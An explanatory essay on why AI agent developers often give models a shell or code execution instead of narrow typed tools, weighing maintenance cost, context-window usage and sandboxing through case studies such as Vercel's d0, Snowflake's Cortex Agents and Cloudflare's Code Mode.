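# Why agent developers default to general-purpose shells and code execution

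## What it means to give an agent a shell, and how common it is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete. The program, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, also keeps a record of the conversation and applies any limits the developer has set. The actions the model can request are called its tools, and the developer chooses them.

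A narrow tool is a function with a fixed name and typed parameters that does one kind of thing. For example, `refund_shipping(order_id)` only refunds the shipping fee on one order. A general-purpose tool takes a whole program or query as its argument. The best-known example is the shell, a program that runs text commands on a computer; the most common one on Linux is bash. Other examples are a Python interpreter and a database connection that runs any query in SQL, the standard database language. Many developers give the model a general-purpose tool even where a handful of narrow functions would cover the job. Ordinary security practice, by contrast, is to give a program only the access its job needs.

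### What happens in one tool call

A language model takes in and produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it retains nothing between runs. The harness therefore has to replay the entire conversation every time it calls the model, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, a guide for programmers. The conversation usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions the user does not see, and the harness sends the tool descriptions along with it.

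Suppose one of those tools is `refund_shipping`. The harness sends the model the tool descriptions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far, and the model starts generating tokens. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, a post for the infrastructure company Cloudflare, describe what comes next. Developers train models to produce a special token, one with no equivalent in ordinary text, that marks the start of a tool call, and a second one that marks its end. Between the two the model writes a short structured message, typically in the JSON data format:

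```
{ "name": "refund_shipping",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042" } }
```

The harness halts the model at the closing marker, reads the name and the arguments, and runs its own function of that name, so the model never accesses the payment system itself. When the function returns, the harness adds the result to the conversation as text (say, "refunded 6.90") and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model's output contains only an answer and no call. Most harnesses also have some other stopping condition. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agent harnesses, reports a default limit of 100 turns in Google's Gemini CLI and 90 iterations in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research.

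This cycle is the same when the tool is a shell. The tool is named `bash`, its only argument is a string called `command`, and the harness runs that string and returns the output. Mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline whose only tool is bash, implements the whole cycle in roughly 100 lines of Python.

A harness can establish less about a shell command before running it than about a typed parameter such as an order number. A few lines of code can check whether an order number is valid, but a command is a program written as free text, and predicting what it will do means analysing it. Some harnesses attempt this, which takes serious engineering. OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, parses each bash command and, for commands that manipulate files, checks whether the paths lie outside the current project. Hermes undoes disguises such as split quotation marks, then compares commands run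 on the local machine with 47 dangerous patterns.

### One request through three interfaces

Suppose a shop's support agent gets a request to find last month's orders that arrived more than seven days late and refund their shipping. Customers placed 400 orders in September, and 12 arrived that late.

**With narrow tools**, the developer has supplied `list_orders(start, end)`, `get_order(order_id)` and `refund_shipping(order_id)`. The model calls `list_orders` and gets 400 order numbers. The list doesn't include delivery dates, so the model calls `get_order` 400 times, compares the promised and actual dates in each result, and then calls `refund_shipping` 12 times, for a total of 413 calls. The model can request several calls in one turn, but every result still passes through its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

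The agent can perform these three actions in any sequence, but it can do nothing else. It cannot refund the price of the goods, change an address or read the staff payroll. It also cannot search for "late orders" directly, because nobody built that filter, and it could not have refunded half the shipping fee if asked. In return, the developer can build the shop's rules into the tools. Ordinary code inside `refund_shipping` can check that the order has arrived, that the fee has not already been refunded, and that the amount matches the original charge. Narrow tools limit the kinds of mistake the agent can make, but it can still refund the wrong order if it misreads a date.

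**With `execute_sql(query)`.** The search now takes one call:

```
SELECT order_id FROM orders
WHERE placed_at >= '2026-09-01' AND placed_at < '2026-10-01'
  AND delivered_at > promised_at + INTERVAL '7 days';
```

The database does the comparison and returns 12 rows. The model can also express questions that the developer didn't foresee, such as which carrier caused most of the delays. "Last month's orders" could mean orders placed in September or orders delivered in September, and the query uses the first meaning without any notice of the ambiguity.

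The refund is harder because SQL, without special extensions, can only read and change what is in the database, and a refund usually happens at an outside payment company. A query that sets `shipping_refunded` to true on those 12 rows moves no money, so the shop's records would show refunds that no customer received. If the shop keeps a table of pending refunds that a separate program pays out, the agent can insert 12 rows there, but this bypasses the checks inside `refund_shipping` unless somebody has rebuilt them as rules in the database. An account that can insert those rows may also be able to do much more, such as run an update without a `WHERE` clause, which would change every order the shop has ever taken. The developer could prevent this by making the account read-only, but then the agent couldn't issue refunds either.

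**With `bash(command)`.** Given a database client, a network connection and a key for the payment service, one command can do the entire job. Here the query above sits in a file:

```
psql -At -f late_orders.sql | while read id; do
  curl -s -X POST "$PAYMENTS_API/refunds" \
    -d order="$id" -d part=shipping
done
```

The first line fetches the late orders, and the loop sends a refund request for each. The agent could just as easily write the results to a spreadsheet, email the customers, install a missing program or edit the shop's own code. If the connection drops after the sixth refund and the agent runs the command again, it will refund the first six customers twice unless the payment service rejects duplicates.

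What the agent can do through bash depends almost entirely on the machine. Without the database client and the payment key, the shell is useless for this request, and the three narrow functions are the better interface. With both in place, the agent can do whatever the account it runs under can do. When a developer replaces narrow tools with a shell, the list of functions no longer limits the agent, so someone has to set limits in the environment where commands run.

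### A scale of interfaces

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that can act on the outside world only by calling a fixed set of narrow tools. For the shop, that program would be a short loop over `list_orders`, `get_order` and `refund_shipping`. It would still make 413 function calls, but the model would make only one request. Cloudflare's version, as Varda and Pai describe it, runs such programs without internet access and keeps the access keys where the model's code can't reach them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that can run any kind of code while limiting what that code can reach.

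| Interface | What the model writes | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | A function name and its arguments | The functions on offer and the checks inside them |
| Program over a fixed catalogue | Code that can act only by calling those functions | The same functions and checks |
| Raw SQL | Any query or update | The rights of the database account |
| Code in a sandbox | Any program | The files, network access and keys inside the sandbox |
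| Shell on the user's own machine | Any command | The user's own rights on that machine |

Researchers comparing interfaces make similar distinctions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents for office work, compares direct tool calls, programs restricted to a catalogue, and shell execution. It also includes a variant in which the agent writes and keeps its own tools.

The rows run from least to most general, which only loosely matches how dangerous each option is. A SQL account that can rewrite the live order table could hurt the shop far more than a Python interpreter in an empty sandbox. A sandbox that holds the payment key offers little protection against bad refunds. Saying that an agent has a shell describes what the model may write but not what the running code can reach, so it helps to consider the two separately.

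### How common shells are

There is good evidence on coding agents because much of their software can be inspected. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all in July 2026 releases. Four come from model developers: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects of very different sizes. Based on the descriptions of the individual systems, nine of the eleven let the model run shell commands: the four from model developers, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes, Pi and OpenCode.

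Aider is the clear exception. Its model calls no tools; it writes its edits as text in an agreed format, and the harness applies them. The eleventh system, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that connects to more than 20 messaging platforms and hands coding work to other agents through plugins. Barbaste and colleagues include it as a contrast and advise readers interested only in coding agents to use the figures for the other ten. Nine of those ten give the model a shell.

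Agents that have a shell vary widely in how many tools they offer. Mini-SWE-agent has only the shell. Pi, a deliberately small open-source agent, has seven tools and exposes four of them by default. OpenCode has 17, Codex has between 25 and 30, Claude Code has 43 typed tools, Hermes registers 69, and OpenClaw registers more than 109.

The Claude Code figure may not match the version that Anthropic was shipping in July. Anthropic does not publish the program's source, so Barbaste and colleagues worked from a snapshot that circulated after the code was exposed in March 2026. Tool counts also vary between studies. In *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), an earlier source-code study of thirteen open-source coding agents, Rombaut counted 17 or more tools in Gemini CLI and 9 or more in OpenHands. Barbaste and colleagues counted 35 or more and 25 or more, respectively. The two studies examined different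 versions and presumably used different rules for what counts as one tool. Whether the true number for Claude Code is 43 or 35 matters less than the fact that it has dozens of tools, including a shell.

In a second study, by Rombaut, ten of thirteen agents have at least one tool in the category he calls "execute", which is somewhat broader than a shell because it also covers more specific tools for running code. Six systems appear in both studies, so the second is only partly independent of the first. It is more useful for its three exceptions, which are Aider, Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Agentless is a fixed sequence of scripts in which the model never runs commands of its own. AutoCodeRover gives its model eight read-only tools for searching code; in a separate stage, the model writes the repair as plain text and the harness extracts it. Developers can evidently build a coding agent without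 a shell, though most in these two samples included one.

The evidence supports some senses of "default" better than others. Nearly every coding agent comes with a shell, but a shell is rarely the *only* tool. mini-SWE-agent is the sole example in either study, and it was released as a minimal reference implementation. The other agents combine the shell with other tools, usually dedicated ones for reading and editing files. The shell is not always the tool of first resort, either. In the March snapshot, Claude Code's system prompt includes an instruction to avoid the shell when a dedicated tool fits, so that the user can follow and review the work more easily. For searching a codebase, however, eight of Rombaut's thirteen agents build no index of the code and rely on the model to navigate it with general text-search commands such as `grep`.

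Shells also differ in what they can reach. Five of the agents that Rombaut examined run their commands in a container, a common form of sandbox. Codex restricts commands through the operating system's own isolation features. Claude Code offers similar isolation, but the user has to turn it on. OpenCode has no operating-system isolation and by default permits most actions inside the project folder without asking. Pi runs its built-in tools with the full rights of the user who started it. The reason given in its documentation is that people would mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI among the agents with no isolation, but Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxing on three operating systems. An unrestricted shell on the user's own machine, the last row of the scale, is therefore a normal product configuration, but far from universal.

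Both studies chose their systems for variety and did not weight them by use, but adoption figures suggest that many people use agents that follow this pattern. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unsanctioned agents on company computers, cites an estimate that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents. According to the paper, products such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode run on developers' laptops with the developers' own privileges, and desktop agents are spreading from developers to analysts, marketers and managers.

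It is much less clear whether agents outside programming routinely get shells. A coding agent has to execute commands to run tests and build software, so a harness designed for coding is weak evidence about what an agent that handles refunds would get. Surveys of deployed agents provide indirect evidence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of them working on agents in deployment, and interviewed 20 deployment teams. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and practitioners deliberately limit autonomy to keep their systems stable. To stay within ten steps, the support agent in the shop example, with its 413 narrow calls, would need either an interface that does more in each step or a better-designed `list_orders`.

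Those figures measure steps and supervision, not which tools the agents have, and an agent that takes ten steps could use bash in all of them. Still, teams that restrict autonomy this tightly seem less likely to provide an unrestricted shell than the makers of a coding product whose sessions run to 100 turns. The safest claim is that a shell is standard in coding agents, normally alongside narrower tools, and that whether to include one is still an open design choice for agents in customer service, finance or administration.

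Developers who favour the general tool give five main reasons. Narrow tools take effort to build and maintain. Their descriptions and results fill the model's context window. Models have trained on far more code and shell commands than tool calls. Hand-built interfaces go out of date as models improve. Agents that work without setup do better in the market.

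## The cost of designing and maintaining narrow tools

The argument from cost concerns the labour that goes into narrow tools. It has four premises:

1. A developer cannot list in advance everything that users will ask for.
2. Each request that the existing tools do not cover needs a new tool or a new parameter.
3. The developer has to describe and test each tool, and tune it again when the model changes.
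4. One general-purpose tool covers all of these requests.

If all four are true, the work on narrow tools keeps growing as users think of new requests, while the work on a general tool stays roughly constant. Past some number of narrow tools, the general tool takes less work.

### How requests multiply

Suppose the managers of the shop want reports. They track 10 metrics, such as revenue and late deliveries, and break each one down in 6 ways, such as by week or by carrier. They can also switch each of 5 filters, such as "new customers only", on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. That makes 10 × 6 × 32 = 1,920 possible reports, and an eleventh metric would add another 192.

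No competent developer would write a separate function for each of the 1,920 questions, because a single function, `get_metric(metric, group_by, filters)`, covers them all. Its description only has to list 10 metrics, 6 groupings and 5 filters, which is 21 options, and an eleventh metric would add one more. The large number of questions is therefore a good argument against very small tools, but a weak one against narrow tools in general.

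The parameterised function fails on questions its parameters don't cover. A manager might want the ratio of two metrics, or the customers who ordered in August but not in September. The developer can add parameters for these, but enough of them amount to a home-made query language, which somebody has to design and document even though SQL already exists.

Block, a payments company, went through these stages with its servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which outside services offer tools to agents. Its first server for Linear, a project-tracking service, had more than 30 tools, and an agent needed four to six calls to find out which issues one colleague was working on. Block then merged related tools into larger ones such as `get_issue_info`, which took the category of information as a parameter, but the agent still had to make the same series of calls. The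 next version had two tools that each accepted a query in GraphQL, a query language for web services. Block also replaced the original tools in its calendar server, because agents could not use them to answer "How many meetings did I have last month?" The new tool runs SQL on a copy of the calendar data.

Block attributes part of the trouble to tools that only copied the operations of the underlying service, and it recommends designing tools around what users want to do. A better set of parameterised tools might therefore have lasted longer. Block also did not end up with a shell. It has two Linear tools, one that only reads and one that makes changes. Block recommends this separation so that users can judge a tool's risk before approving it.

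Cloudflare had the same problem on a larger scale. Its programming interface has over 2,500 endpoints, or separate addresses for operations such as changing a firewall rule, and the company concluded that hand-maintained servers could not keep up. Matt Carey's later Cloudflare post, *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens*, explains how the company instead applied Code Mode, its version of programmatic tool calling, to the whole interface. The agent gets two tools: `search()`, which runs code over the machine-readable specification of the interface, and `execute()`, which runs code that calls the endpoints. When Cloudflare adds a product, nobody has to write a new tool definition. The code runs in a sandbox without a file system and has only the permissions that the user approved. Cloudflare also considered shell commands, but noted that a shell has a much broader attack surface.

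The argument is also weaker for actions than for questions. The shop might need a dozen actions, such as refunding shipping or changing an address, and they do not combine the way filters do. Each action needs its own checks, which the developer has to write whichever interface the model uses.

### What a narrow tool costs after somebody has written it

Writing a tool's function is often less work than testing and revising the tool. Anthropic's guide *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends building a prototype, collecting realistic tasks with checkable answers, running an agent on them, and then revising the tools based on the transcripts. When Anthropic launched a web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to its searches, which made the results worse until the developers improved the tool's description. Whether the service's name came at the start or the end of each tool name also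 affected performance, and the effects varied by model, so a developer who switches models can't assume that the old wording still works.

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes designing and revising narrow tools for Claude Code. The tool for asking the user questions took three attempts. The developers first added questions to the tool that presents a plan, which confused the model. They then asked the model to write its questions in a fixed text format, which it did unreliably. The third attempt, a separate tool, worked. Another tool kept a to-do list because early models lost track of their work, and the harness inserted a reminder every five turns. Later models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when the plan needed to change. The team replaced the tool with one that also lets several agents coordinate.

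Both accounts support the premise that tools need upkeep, though neither gives a figure in hours. Anthropic still does that upkeep. It counts about 20 tools in Claude Code in addition to the shell's general capabilities, and the team sets a high bar for adding another.

Developers can reduce the work of designing and maintaining narrow tools. Anthropic's guide recommends building a few tools around common workflows, such as one `get_customer_context` instead of separate functions for a customer's details, transactions and notes. It also recommends giving the test transcripts to Claude Code, which can revise many tools at once. On held-out test tasks, this process improved even on tools that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand. If a coding agent can do most of the maintenance, narrow tools still need upkeep, but that is a weaker reason to avoid them than when people did all of it.

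A general tool needs some upkeep as well. Ronacher (2025), in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, notes that command-line programs differ between platforms and versions and sometimes lack documentation, so agents often fail the first time they use one. He proposes a single tool that runs Python and keeps its state between calls. He built one around pexpect, a library for controlling interactive programs, instead of writing wrappers for up to 36 functions. He also tried replacing about 30 browser-control tools with one that accepts JavaScript. That left far fewer definitions to maintain, but he concedes that it did not yet outperform the original set.

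### Vercel's rebuild of d0

Vercel, which sells hosting and software for web and AI applications, deleted most of the tools from one of its agents, d0, and published before-and-after figures. Employees ask d0 questions about company data in Slack, and it answers them by writing and running a SQL query.

According to Vercel's December 2025 post *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, the first version of the agent had 17 tools. Several searched for information about the data, such as `SearchCatalog`, `SearchSchema` and `LoadEntityDetails`. `JoinPathFinder` worked out how to connect tables, `GenerateAnalysisPlan` produced a plan, and `SyntaxValidator` checked the query. `ExecuteSQL` ran it, and other tools formatted, charted and explained the result. The developers also wrote extensive prompts and custom code to select the parts of the schema they expected the model to need. They had to add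 a patch for every unusual case and recalibrate the constraints after every model update. Eventually, they were spending more time maintaining all of this than improving the agent.

In the rebuilt version, the model (Claude Opus 4.5) gets a bash tool inside a sandbox. The sandbox contains the files of Vercel's semantic layer, a maintained set of definitions of the company's metrics and of how its tables join. The model searches and reads these files with standard commands such as `grep` and `cat`, then writes its query. Vercel compared the two versions on five queries:

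| Measure | 17 tools | Rebuilt around bash |
|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The old version failed on its worst query after 724 seconds and 100 steps. The new version answered the same query in 141 seconds and 19 steps.

The difference in success rate comes down to that one query. An agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in twenty attempts, so the perfect score is weak evidence that d0 is reliable. Vercel's *1,200 analytics requests a day*, the announcement of a talk, gives the actual daily workload of the company's analytics agent. The averages are also hard to interpret. The failed run's 100 steps alone would bring the average over five queries to at least 20, so the reported average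 of about 12 cannot include that run, and Vercel does not explain which runs it counted. The speed gain is large enough to take seriously, but the follow-up test by Braintrust, which makes evaluation software, is more useful for comparing accuracy.

A more basic problem with using d0 as evidence for the whole argument is that the old version could already run any query the model wrote. Vercel describes the rebuilt agent as having a single tool, but the code in the post lists two, the bash tool and `ExecuteSQL`, and the old version also had `ExecuteSQL`. The other 16 tools helped the model prepare a query or present its results; they did not each answer a particular type of question. Deleting them may well have saved maintenance, but it did not solve a problem of requests that no tool covered. According to a Vercel webinar page, the old design had a function for every metric, and the team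 stopped writing tools for each new performance indicator, but the published list contains no such functions. The webinar may refer to an earlier version, or its description may be loose.

The shell had a limited role, running in a sandbox filled with documentation. The company's data came through `ExecuteSQL`, which the webinar page describes as using a read-only schema. On the earlier scale, d0 combines code in a sandbox with raw SQL and does not run a shell on a machine full of company credentials.

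Vercel says the rebuild only worked because its semantic layer was already good documentation. If names are inconsistent and joins are undocumented, Vercel warns, "You'll just get faster bad queries." Vercel's *OSS Data Analyst*, an open-source agent built on the same design, can adapt to a new database schema without changes to its prompt because the knowledge is in the semantic-layer files, which somebody still has to supply. Vercel also sells the sandbox in which the new d0 runs, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test.

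Vercel did not test a smaller set of well-chosen tools either. OpenAI came closer to such a test with its internal data agent. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), based on an interview with OpenAI's head of data platform engineering, reports that the team first connected about 40 tools, and the model often picked the wrong one because several did similar jobs. Removing the overlaps and capping the number at about 13 fixed the problem. GitHub similarly cut its Copilot assistant's built-in tools from 40 to 13 core ones, and success rates on coding benchmarks improved, although GitHub changed how the assistant selects tools at the same time. Some of d0's improvement may therefore have come from removing unnecessary tools, which a developer can do without switching to bash.

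### Snowflake's move to direct SQL

In April 2026, the data-warehouse company Snowflake removed a specialised component from Cortex Agents, its product for answering questions about a customer's data. Until then, an agent passed each question to a separate service, Cortex Analyst, which wrote the SQL. An earlier Snowflake engineering post describes that service as a collection of SQL-writing agents, each using a different language model. The main agent now writes the SQL itself. *Improved SQL generation in Cortex Agents* (Snowflake, 2026) reports better accuracy and shorter delays but gives no figures.

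This supports only a limited version of the claim that model progress can make specialised machinery unnecessary. The step that generates SQL became simpler, but the agents still rely on semantic views, Snowflake's form of semantic layer, in which customers define their metrics and the relationships between tables. When Snowflake (2026) recommended in August that customers move from the standalone Analyst service to Cortex Agents, it said their existing views and verified queries would carry over unchanged.

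Writing the definitions also takes much of the labour. Snowflake itself calls creating a robust semantic view "deceptively difficult", because a few missing descriptions can prevent useful answers without producing an error message, and analysts get stuck in a slow loop of editing and testing. Anthropic recommends much the same loop for narrow tools. Snowflake has since automated part of the editing and testing by comparing generated queries with known correct ones.

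Direct generation also created some maintenance work. The Snowflake notice tells customers to update any application that looks for the old response type and any monitoring query that filters on it. This is probably a small amount of work, but it fell on customers who had not chosen the change.

### An illustrative break-even model

How much time a general tool saves depends on what the developer counts as part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each narrow tool takes 5 working days a year to test, document and adjust. A shell with a properly maintained sandbox takes 6 days for the tool itself and 48 for isolation, access keys and security updates, or 54 in total. Ten narrow tools would take 50 days and eleven would take 55, so the shell takes less time if the developer would otherwise need at least eleven narrow tools.

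The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Yearly cost of the shell | Shell is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 54 days | 11 tools |
| The developer skips the sandbox | 6 days | 2 tools |
| A coding agent halves the upkeep of each narrow tool | 54 days | 22 tools |
| Four agents share one sandbox | 18 days per agent | 4 tools |
| The shell needs 20 extra days of documentation | 74 days | 15 tools |

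On the base figures, the shop should keep its support agent's three narrow tools, which take 15 days of work a year, compared with 54 for a shell. A large company that already runs sandboxes for other agents could reasonably choose the shell even to replace a small set of tools, since it already does most of the fixed work.

Skipping the sandbox makes the shell appear to save work almost immediately, which probably explains part of its appeal to a developer with a deadline. But the model counts only working days. It omits the value of finishing more tasks, the token costs of either interface, and the losses when a command does damage, which may fall on someone other than the developer. A developer who compares well-tested narrow tools with an unprotected shell is also counting the work of adding safeguards to the tools but not to the shell.

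### Which costs disappear and which move

A general tool does remove some work. Nobody has to write a wrapper for each operation, maintain its description, or choose between two functions that do nearly the same thing. When a user asks an unusual question, the model can often write a new query without waiting for the developer. Developers can also delete code that helped a weaker model, such as d0's planning and validation tools, once a stronger model no longer needs it.

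The knowledge inside a narrow tool is still needed after the tool is removed. A function that calculates revenue contains a decision about whether to subtract refunds, and without the function, that decision has to be in a document that the model will find and follow. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes six layers of such context, including expert descriptions of tables, information extracted from the code that produces them, and saved corrections from past conversations. According to ByteByteGo, the agent itself is simple, and most of the engineering goes into preparing this context.

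Automation can reduce the documentation work too. Rothrock (2026), in *The Semantic Layer Nobody Maintains*, explains that manually maintained definitions go out of date when someone renames a column and forgets to update them. At AngelList, an investment platform, a script therefore regenerates the catalogue of more than 1,400 prepared tables each time a programmer merges a change to them. People still validate the glossary of business terms and add a warning when the agent picks a misleading table. Rothrock acknowledges that AngelList's agent is only very likely to use the agreed definition of a metric, whereas a conventional semantic layer guarantees that a query for the metric will use it.

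Using a general-purpose tool also moves the work of limiting the agent's access from the tool's design to the permission system. OpenAI's data agent can query only the tables that the person asking already has permission to see, so the team could reuse its existing access controls. A company without such controls would have to build them before giving its staff an agent that writes raw SQL, or accept that anyone who can talk to the agent can read everything its account can read.

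Review also becomes harder. A supervisor can understand `refund_shipping("A-1042")` at a glance, but Xu and colleagues show a SQL statement of more than 180 lines and note that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. Their team continuously tests the agent on questions for which people have written the correct query by hand. Rothrock has AngelList's agent show its SQL with every answer, which helps only users who can read SQL. The maintenance argument is therefore strongest for varied, read-only questions in an organisation that already has good documentation and access controls. Even there, it supports a query tool, or code that calls an approved interface, at least as well as a shell.

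## The cost of tool descriptions and results in the model's context

Even well-designed narrow tools take up space in the model's context window. The model has to read every tool's description before it starts work, and then every result, including results it only copies into the next call. The developer pays for those tokens, the user waits while the model processes them, and less of the context window is left for the task. A shell needs one short description, and a single command can pass data between programs without showing it to the model. Developers who make this argument conclude that an agent with many tools should write code instead of calling the tools one by one.

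### How the two costs add up

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives figures for an agent connected to five MCP servers. The descriptions of GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens, Slack's 11 take 21,000, and three monitoring services with 12 tools between them take 8,000. That makes 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

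The length of each description matters as much as the number of tools. In those figures, a Slack tool averages about 1,900 tokens and a GitHub tool about 740, while *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) assumes 200 in its example. At those rates, the three tools of the shop's support agent would take between 600 and 5,700 tokens, less than 3% of a 200,000-token window. Descriptions therefore take up a serious amount of context for an agent connected to many services, but a negligible amount for an agent with one job. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from, according to the *Tool search tool* page of Anthropic's developer documentation.

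Results accumulate as the agent works. *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training models to call tools from inside programs, expresses the size of the context as a sum:

```
context after T calls = starting context
                      + (call 1 + result 1) + ... + (call T + result T)
```

Suppose each of the shop's 400 `get_order` calls takes 40 tokens to write and returns a 150-token record. The calls and results add 400 × 190 = 76,000 tokens to the context, nearly all of them about orders that arrived on time. If the model makes one call per turn, the harness also resends the growing conversation each turn, so the model processes about 15 million tokens of old calls and results in total. Requesting all 400 records in one turn avoids almost all of that reprocessing. Model providers also cache the opening part of a conversation, which lowers the price of processing it again, but cached text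 still takes up space in the context window.

Larger context windows make an agent less likely to run out of space, but the tokens still cost money. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that OpenAI charged double its standard rate once the input to its new one-million-token model passed 272,000 tokens.

### From Google Drive to Salesforce

In November 2025, Anthropic illustrated the problem with a user who asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales lead in Salesforce, a customer database. With direct tool calls, the job goes as follows:

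1. The model calls the Drive tool with the document's ID.
2. The harness adds the whole transcript to the conversation, and the model reads it.
3. The model calls the Salesforce tool, writing out the whole transcript again as one of the arguments.
4. The harness sends that copy to Salesforce.

Anthropic estimates that passing the transcript of a two-hour meeting through the model from one tool to another could add 50,000 tokens, about half for reading it and half for writing it out again. The model adds nothing to the transcript in the process. Writing it out is worse than reading it, because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens and the model may make copying mistakes. A longer document might not fit in the context window at all.

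Anthropic's alternative turns every MCP tool into a small TypeScript file (TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with declared types). The agent lists the folder of available servers, opens the two files it needs, and writes a program along these lines:

```
const doc = await drive.getDocument({ documentId: docId });
await salesforce.updateRecord({ recordId: leadId,
                                data: { Notes: doc.content } });
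```

The transcript passes from one service to the other in the variable `doc` without entering the model's context. This also helps with privacy, since a workflow can handle confidential material the same way.

Anthropic claims that this approach reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, a 98.7% reduction. The figure is an illustration. Anthropic published no experiment behind it, and the post does not specify the model, the number of tools, or how the 150,000 tokens divide between descriptions and results. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, a short commentary on the post, liked the design but noted that Anthropic had released no code to run it. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) includes a 98.7% reduction among results that it describes as independent validation, but this may well be the same estimate, since it matches Anthropic's figure to the decimal place.

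The example also saves context in two ways that a developer can get separately. Opening only two tool files reduces the tokens taken up by descriptions, and keeping the transcript in a variable reduces the tokens taken up by results. Neither requires the model to write code. A developer could build one narrow tool, `attach_drive_file(file_id, lead_id)`, that does the whole transfer. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a more general method, in which an argument can refer to the result of an earlier call. The model writes something like `$1.content`, and the harness fills in the text. These references can copy a result or pick out a field, but they can't compare two dates, so the shop would still need code or a better search tool to find its late orders.

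### How Code Mode works

Cloudflare had published a working version of the same idea two months earlier. In Code Mode, as Varda and Pai describe it, Cloudflare's software fetches each MCP server's list of tools and converts it into a TypeScript interface, with the tool descriptions as comments. The model gets a single tool that runs TypeScript. It writes one program that calls as many of the interface's functions as it needs, and whatever the program prints goes back into the conversation.

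The program runs in an isolate, a separate JavaScript environment that starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. Cloudflare creates a new isolate for each program and discards it afterward. Inside the isolate, the standard functions for opening a network connection produce an error. The program instead receives objects called bindings, each representing one connected MCP server. When the program calls a function on a binding, supervising software outside the isolate adds the access key to the request and forwards it to the server.

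This first version mainly reduced the space that results took up in the model's context. Cloudflare still loaded the entire TypeScript interface, so a large catalogue of tools took up a lot of room. But Varda and Pai found that models could handle more tools when they were presented as TypeScript, and thought this might be because models have seen so much real TypeScript in training.

Carey's February 2026 version for Cloudflare's own programming interface also reduces the tokens used by tool descriptions. Its two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, take up about 1,000 tokens together and cover all of the roughly 2,500 endpoints. Carey says an equivalent set of separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens. In a later interview, Carey said those tools would still take about 240,000 tokens with only their required parameters.

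The model never reads the full specification. If a user asks for protection against a flood of malicious traffic, the model writes a short program that searches the specification for firewall endpoints and returns ten. The model then looks up the details of one endpoint, checks the customer's current settings, and fetches the rules it may need to change. The sequence takes four tool calls. The results of each call still enter the context, so a task uses more than the 1,000 tokens needed to make the tools available.

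The comparison with 1.17 million tokens also overstates the reduction, because nobody was loading that much. According to Carey, Cloudflare previously ran 13 or 14 separate MCP servers, and each product team picked perhaps six to ten operations to offer, for a total of about 100 tools. At Cloudflare's average of roughly 470 tokens per endpoint, an agent connected to all of them would have loaded about 47,000 tokens. Going from 47,000 to 1,000 is still a large reduction, but the bigger change is that the agent can now reach 2,500 operations instead of about 100.

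Because of that wider reach, the permissions the user grants when connecting matter more. In Carey's demonstration, the agent's first attempt to publish a web application failed because he had given it read-only access. A user who had granted every permission would not have had that protection.

### Loading descriptions on demand

Developers can keep ordinary narrow tools and still avoid most of the cost of describing them. Anthropic's version, called tool search, works as follows:

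1. The developer sends all the tool definitions to Anthropic's servers, marking most of them as deferred.
2. The model's context initially contains only the search tool and any tools the developer did not defer. Anthropic recommends leaving the three to five most-used tools in place.
3. When the model needs something else, it searches the names and descriptions, either with a text pattern or with ordinary keywords.
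4. The server adds the full definitions of the best matches, up to five by default, to the conversation.
5. The model calls one of them in the usual way.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, the context used before any work begins falls from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model's smaller gain suggests that more capable models handle long tool lists better.

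OpenAI offers the same feature. In its internal test on 250 tasks across 36 MCP servers, tool search cut total token use by 47%, and The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that accuracy held steady. The saving is smaller than in Anthropic's example partly because OpenAI counted all the tokens used, including the results, which tool search doesn't reduce. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Tool search*, the model still sees the name and description of each individually deferred function, so grouping functions under one heading saves more. One of OpenAI's developer interfaces now defers MCP tools automatically where the model supports it.

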